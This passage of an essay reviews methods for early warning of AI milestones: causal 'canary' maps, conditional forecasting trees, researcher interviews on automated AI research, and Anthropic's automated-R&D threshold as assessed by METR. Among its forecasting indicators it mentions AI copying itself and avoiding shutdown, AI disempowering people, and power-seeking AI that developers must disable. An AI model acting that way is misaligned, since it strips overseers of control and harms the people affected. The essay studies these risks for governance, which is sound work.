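Even if two capabilities have a common cause, one can still give warning of the other. Canaries in mines collapsed before the miners did because they were more sensitive to the same gas. A panel that took scaling seriously could look for abilities that tend to appear in smaller models than dangerous abilities do, whether or not one helps with the other. Unlike counting arrows on the map, this would depend more on measurements of existing models than on what experts think a capability requires.

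Scaling didn't bring every capability at once, and continual learning is one that it improved but didn't solve. Lampinen argues that researchers spent years trying to prevent catastrophic forgetting in small networks, while larger, pretrained models forget much less. In his view, the field had concentrated on the wrong problem. Models are still bad at using earlier learning to master a new subject faster, as a mathematician does after learning hundreds of concepts.

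Estimates of the remaining lead time differ. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, predicted a satisfying solution to continual learning in 2026. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* argues that methods based on updating a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, may be closer than most people assume, and that the path to human-level AI could then be short. Some of the experts AISI interviewed thought human-level AI was impossible without continual learning. Lampinen doubts that continual learning is necessary for any particular goal, citing the new insights that models have recently produced. If he is right, a regulator who waited for this milestone could miss the target event.

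Nobody can calculate the lead time to HLMI itself, because there is no agreed test for it. Cremer acknowledged in her interview study that suitable cognitive tests for algorithms did not exist.

### Wrong arrows and vague milestones

When a map doesn't match events, either an arrow is wrong or a milestone is too vague for anyone to tell when it was reached. An arrow from A to B is wrong if reaching A doesn't make B easier. An arrow that means A is necessary for B is also wrong if B is reached without A. Checking for either error requires knowing whether A has been reached.

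Flexible memory fails this requirement. If it means storing new knowledge durably and carrying it over to later tasks, GPT-5 scored zero on something very close to it. Yet AI agents of that period were getting steadily better at long tasks, so the claim that they needed flexible memory to improve looks wrong. If flexible memory also includes notes and the text that a model can process at one time, models have had a version of it for years. The arrow from flexible memory to long tasks is consistent with this, but models reached the canary without anyone announcing it, and continual learning has been slow to follow.

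Experiments from 2026 give some support to the arrow from memory to continual learning. In *Learning on the Job* (2026), an agent with fixed weights succeeded in 6.4% of attempts at a set of 97 tasks. Stored experience raised this to 10.3%, and instructions raised it to 17.0%. However, the gains were fragile. The agent kept only 65% of the solutions it had found when it used instructions, compared with 88% when it used experience, and all three versions succeeded in all four attempts on only 3.1% of the tasks.

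In *CLaaS*, Fallah, Naihin and colleagues (2026) updated the weights instead. On an adversarial task, this led to less forgetting and better performance on later scenarios than learning from text in the prompt. Storing past attempts and training on them repeatedly was critical to learning from few examples. Memory helped here too, but as part of the training procedure, which is rather different from the ability that Cremer's interviewees described.

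Continual learning is too broad to check as a single milestone. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compared eight methods on the same small language model. One method, which repeatedly rewrites the model's instructions, improved performance on financial questions by almost 40%, but nearly all of the gain disappeared after the model moved on to biology. A method in which the model learns partly from its own earlier version was the only one to finish all three subjects at or above its starting level. But methods of that kind struggled to replace outdated facts, a task at which reinforcement learning did best. The researchers conclude that continual learning is "not a single capability". A regulator's conclusion about whether the milestone had been reached would have depended on which test it used.

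Cremer and Whittlestone expected some milestones to split like this. The repair is to replace "continual learning" with narrower milestones, such as "replaces an outdated fact without losing others", and to agree on a test for each before drawing arrows. Better definitions won't fix an arrow that is wrong because the experts misunderstood what depends on what. Only the claim above about memory and long tasks is specific enough to look like an error of this kind, and only on one reading of "flexible memory". Most of the other milestones are too vague to tell whether their arrows were right.

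### Could the map speed up AI research?

In 2020, Cremer and Whittlestone were concerned that a map of milestones could also serve as a research plan. They advised anyone identifying canaries to consider the risks of progress on them and to discuss those risks with AI developers. By 2021 they had concluded that the benefits probably outweighed the danger, though they estimated neither. Their main reason was that the method would make expert knowledge available to the wider public, including people with little say in debates about AI.

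Cremer's paper on the same interviews instead presents the experts' disagreements as a road map for progress in AI, and recommends turning them into experiments, benchmarks and competitions. It suggests that pessimists set the tasks that would change their minds, and that optimists try to solve them with deep learning. The paper's stated goal is a better scientific understanding of intelligence. But it is hard to build a warning system for regulators from the 25 interviews without also giving developers a research agenda.

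The published map probably did little harm. Many of the limitations were already receiving a lot of attention when Cremer asked about them, and a two-author sketch with milestones as broad as "common sense" was unlikely to change a laboratory's research direction. A better map would be riskier because developers could act on a newly identified bottleneck within weeks, while a citizens' jury or a regulator would need months.

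Making the milestones easier to check would add to the risk. In 2020, Cremer and Whittlestone proposed creating metrics and benchmarks for the canaries, which would help with the vagueness described above. But AISI points out that when researchers can easily check a model's answers, they can more easily produce a reward signal to train it. Regulators could use a precise public test to see when a canary had arrived, but developers could also train models on it. Keeping some of the test questions secret would reduce this problem, but developers would still know which ability to work on.

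## How the proposal was received and what later work did

Researchers seem to have cited the canaries article more often than they have used its method. *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* (2024), for example, cites it among more than a hundred works. Such citations show that people who write about AI governance know the article, but they don't show whether the method works.

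Koessler and Schuett (2023) made the clearest direct use of the proposal in *Risk assessment at AGI companies*. They reviewed ten techniques from other fields, including aviation, finance and nuclear power, that AI companies could use to assess catastrophic risks. One was causal mapping, and they reprinted Cremer and Whittlestone's HLMI map as an example. They suggest that a company map the dangerous capabilities it already worries about, to see which ones enable or hinder others, and use the map to decide what to test its models for. A company might learn how a model's awareness of its own situation affects its tendency to seek power.

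Koessler and Schuett's approach keeps the map but drops most of the surrounding proposal, since a company would manage its own risks and the public would have no part. They also write that Cremer and Whittlestone "found" three capabilities that may be crucial enablers. That overstates the result, because the two drew the map themselves as an illustration.

Koessler and Schuett think causal mapping is fairly simple and quick. Mapping software would let experts contribute anonymously, so employees of rival companies might be able to work on one map without revealing business secrets. Its main limitation, they say, is that an ordinary causal map gives no probabilities. Fuzzy maps can add numbers, but people don't typically use the technique that way. They recommend causal mapping and strongly recommend the Delphi technique, in which experts make forecasts independently, read one another's anonymized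 reasoning, and then revise their forecasts.

More than five years after the article appeared, nobody seems to have published a study using all three steps of the canaries method with a panel of experts, so it is still unknown whether the method works. Other researchers have since worked on the same task with different tools.

### Conditional trees

The Forecasting Research Institute also interviewed experts to find early warning signs, but it attached probabilities to them. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) describes interviews with 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three "superforecasters", people with a strong record of accurate short-term forecasts. The related methods it names include Delphi and the elicitation of Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of how the probability of one event depends on others.

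Each interview took about an hour. The interviewee first answered the "ultimate question" by estimating the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The interviewer then asked for events that were at least 10% likely to happen by an early date, often 2030, and that would raise the estimate a lot. The interviewee chose one and gave a new estimate assuming it had happened. They then repeated this for one or two later dates, usually assuming that the earlier events had happened too, so the finished tree shows a path of increasingly strong warnings.

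The researchers turned these events into 75 questions that someone could later answer with a clear yes or no. A warning about AI systems disempowering people became a list of thresholds, such as AI systems preventing at least 5% of a country's voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election. Milestones on the HLMI map, such as "flexible memory", were never turned into questions of this kind.

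A link in a conditional tree can connect two capabilities that both result from larger training runs, because links don't have to be causal.

### How to calculate informativeness

McCaslin and colleagues ranked the questions by how much a forecaster would expect to learn from the answer. Suppose a forecaster gives the ultimate question a probability *p*, and would change it to *q* after learning whether some indicator event happened. The size of that change is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

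D = *q* log₂(*q*/*p*) + (1 − *q*) log₂((1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*))

The forecaster calculates D for both possible answers and averages the two values, weighting each by the probability of that answer. The indicator's informativeness is this average as a percentage of the entropy of the original forecast, which is the most anyone could learn about the ultimate question. An indicator that always settled the ultimate question would score 100%.

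Here are two invented indicators for a forecaster who starts at 10%.

| | Indicator 1 | Indicator 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that it happens | 20% | 1% |
| New estimate if it happens | 30% | 80% |
| New estimate if it doesn't | 5% | 9.3% |
| Average information gained | 0.064 bits | 0.020 bits |
| Share of the maximum (0.469 bits) | 13.6% | 4.3% |

The estimates in the third row follow from the others, because the two possible new estimates must average to the original 10%. Indicator 2 would be far more alarming if it happened, but it scores lower because it almost certainly won't. Counting arrows on a causal map doesn't account for how likely a milestone is, so one with many arrows could become a canary even if nobody expected to see it in time.

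Eight superforecasters rated a shortlist of the new questions and ten popular AI questions from forecasting websites. The best new question, whether AI would cause large-scale deaths and meet an ineffectual response, scored 6.3%. It was followed by questions about AI systems disempowering people (3.6%), revenue from deep learning (1.7%), and a power-seeking AI that its developers have to disable (1.6%). The best popular question scored 0.28%, and one about machines reaching parity with human intelligence scored 0.14%. Among questions with answers due by 2030, the new ones were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones.

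Asking experts what would change their minds seems to produce better indicators than choosing ones forecasters already discuss. But the scores are low, and with only eight raters they are not very stable. Much of the disempowerment question's score came from one person, and for every question, at least one rater would have learned little or nothing from the answer. The scores also measure how much people expect to change their minds, which may differ from how much they would or should. The researchers plan to check this as answers come in from 2030.

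The top indicator is also a poor early warning because it is already a catastrophe. The superforecasters learned most from concrete harm, while the experts put more weight on whether researchers had aligned AI with human intentions. The low score for machine parity suggests that technical milestones like those on Cremer and Whittlestone's map may not change many minds about risk, although neither group was asked about HLMI, which is a different target from extinction.

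When the Forecasting Research Institute summarised the study online, a reader named Will Aldred questioned the finding that experts thought extinction more than twice as likely if AI systems disempowered people on a large scale than if they didn't. Aldred pointed out that such an event might also prompt governments to act and so reduce the risk. The institute replied that only four to six experts had rated each question, and that participants in another of its studies did expect a series of AI disasters to lower the risk, mostly for Aldred's reason. Canaries have the same problem, because if people respond well to one, the target event may never happen and the warning will look like a false alarm.

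### Would a warning settle the argument?

In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. They spent eight weeks reading, debating and looking for events before 2030 that would change their minds about the probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100. The concerned group's median estimate fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%.

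One of the best indicators found would, on average, narrow the 22.7-point gap between sceptics and concerned participants by about 1.2 points, or roughly 5%. A strong candidate was whether METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, or a similar group would find that AI could do things like copy itself and avoid being shut down. Sceptics said real demonstrations would move them more than theoretical arguments. Concerned participants would worry less if years went by without such a finding.

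An event with an expected change of only 1.2 points could still change a lot if it happened. For example, an event with a 10% chance of happening that would close half of a 22-point gap closes only about 1.1 points on average, if its absence changes nothing. The institute adds that people who disagree a lot are unlikely to find a single question that would resolve much of their disagreement, because if they had one they would probably disagree less already.

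Still, the result is discouraging for anyone who hopes that a canary will produce agreement about AI's long-run effects. The two sides already agreed about much of what a map like Cremer and Whittlestone's covers. Both thought it about 90% likely that AI would outperform people in almost all economically relevant fields by 2100. They disagreed about what would happen afterwards, including how soon AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future (2045 for the median concerned participant and 2450 for the median sceptic). Progress in many AI capabilities and AI's near-term economic effects both turned out to be weak indicators.

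Canaries for nearer and narrower events are easier to act on. People don't need to agree about extinction to respond to evidence that chatbots can change votes, and a regulator can often act while experts still disagree. A panel would do better to choose a target event that its members expect to interpret the same way.

### Milestones for automated AI research

Automated AI research is one such nearer event, and many researchers think it could speed up everything else. Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). They asked which milestones or evidence would considerably change the researchers' views. That question would suit the first step of the canaries method, though they do not cite the article.

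Coding ability was the most common answer, with eight mentions. Several people mentioned METR's measurements of how long a task AI can complete on its own, and one would watch for AI completing tasks that take a person 40 hours. Others wanted a single impressive demonstration, even an unreliable one. One researcher suggested an AI that trains a model with seven billion parameters almost entirely by itself. Another suggested an AI that invents a new training method and shows that it works on a model with 30 billion parameters. These milestones are much easier to check than most of the HLMI ones, probably because the event was closer and the interviewees knew the work from daily experience.

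A panel of researchers from the leading AI companies would probably produce a different map from a panel of academics. The company researchers mostly saw a clear path to automated research, while academics more often expected major obstacles. Only 25 of the 182 people invited agreed to take part, so the sample may not represent either group well.

Monitoring could also be difficult. Of the 20 interviewees who gave a clear view, half expected companies to keep models that can do AI research for internal use. Cremer and Whittlestone had proposed watching published research, which would miss a milestone that a company reached but did not publish. One interviewee would see it as evidence of rapid progress if companies kept very advanced systems to themselves.

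The interviewees were divided over "red lines", limits that should trigger a major response when AI crosses them. A forecasting researcher said that "the more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the risk behind it. Canaries face the same trade-off. People worry about AI improving itself, but that is hard to measure, and a test score that is easy to measure may rise for other reasons. Many interviewees who doubted red lines preferred requiring companies to report their progress.

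Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) take a position in between in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from RAND, a US policy research organisation. They advise governments to choose observable triggers for *reassessing* their plans, such as AI completing software projects that last several weeks or automating more than half of AI research. They consider the speed-up of AI research the most relevant leading indicator of rapid gains, but expect companies to be reluctant to share figures on it.

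### How to test a warning signal

A list of plausible indicators still needs testing, and *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026) shows what a proper test involves. Howe trained 45 very small language models on an artificial language. Thirty learned "induction", the ability to continue a sequence that appeared earlier in the text. The other 15 could not learn it because Howe had removed all repetition from their training text or given them too few layers.

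The warning sign was a component inside the model that looks back at the previous word, which researchers already knew was a building block of induction. Howe set an alarm to go off when this component reached a certain strength. Induction followed a median of 975 training steps later, a lead time of about 15% of the training run. Another signal, the model's overall error in predicting text, ranked which models would learn induction first just as well. But its median warning was only 50 steps, so it was detecting the change as it happened.

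The 15 models that never learned induction were used to test for false alarms. The alarm never went off in the ten trained without repetition. Howe then designed a second language in which looking at the previous word was useful for another reason, and blocked induction in ten more models. The alarm went off in all ten of these. Also requiring an early trace of copying in the model's behaviour removed all the false alarms and gave a median lead time of 1,900 steps.

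Howe could tell that the first alarm was unreliable in the second language only because some of the models couldn't learn the ability. But ten runs without a false alarm are limited evidence, since a signal with a true false-alarm rate of 26% would produce the same result about one time in 20.

Howe also fixed the forecasting rule in advance and tested it on new models. It predicted the right interval for all 10 in one test and 9 of 10 in another. Later experiments showed that the 975-step gap changed with the training settings, but the alarm usually came about 84% of the way to induction, so an alarm at step 5,000 would suggest induction at about step 5,950. These results cover one well-understood ability in tiny models, and Howe doesn't claim that the rule would work on the largest ones.

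No one has tested canaries for society-wide events this way, and a full test is impossible because the history of AI can't be rerun with one milestone removed. But past predictions can supply some cases in which a milestone was reached and the expected event didn't happen. Some early AI researchers thought a machine that could play chess well would have captured the core of human intelligence, yet IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997 and general intelligence did not follow. Collecting such cases would give a rough idea of how often experts' milestones are false alarms. Panels could also publish their canaries with dates and tests attached, which would prevent the panels from reinterpreting them afterwards.

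Howe's second language suggests that a panel could also ask what else might cause each proposed canary to appear, and look for a second sign to combine with it. Sentiment analysis, for example, can improve because companies want to sort customer reviews, whether or not anyone is building a better political bot.

### Thresholds that commit a company

AI companies have developed their own warning systems by setting capability thresholds in their safety policies. One of Anthropic's thresholds is for AI-assisted research doubling the pace at which AI capabilities improve. On 10 November 2026, the company announced in an amended filing for its stock-market listing that it had met this threshold. Zinner reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) that the company based this on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on what it had observed from current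 models. According to a document published the day before the announcement, Anthropic's newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though the company was uncertain about this.

The decision followed months of dispute over the evidence. In May, METR (2026) had concluded that an earlier Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. Anthropic was less sure in the private version, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), and METR calculated that one indicator in that version implied a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that models from mid-July had plausibly already crossed the threshold.

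METR's investigation lasted 11 weeks and included interviews with about 15 employees, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively put AI's share of the current speed-up at 80%. But the estimated speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 times when it included other companies' models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives METR's overall range as roughly 1.3 to 3. Measurement alone could not show whether the true figure was above or below two, so somebody had to judge.

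Anthropic's threshold differs from a canary in who makes that judgment and in what happens next.

| | Canary | Anthropic's threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets it | A mixed panel of outside experts | Anthropic |
| Who sees the evidence | Ideally anyone, through published research | Anthropic, and METR in part; the public sees a redacted version |
| What must follow | Nothing fixed; the aim is monitoring and public deliberation | Whatever Anthropic's safety policy requires |

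The threshold has the advantage of applying to an organisation that can act on it at once and has much better information than any outside panel. Using expected progress can also give more time to prepare than waiting for an observed doubling. But outsiders can't easily check an expectation, and in this case they can't see much of the evidence behind it. METR states in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster.

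The commitment is also weaker than it looks, because Anthropic wrote the policy, decides when it has met the threshold, and can revise both the policy and the threshold. Cremer and Whittlestone argued that people affected by AI should have a say in how society governs it, but the public learned of the decision from a document meant for investors.
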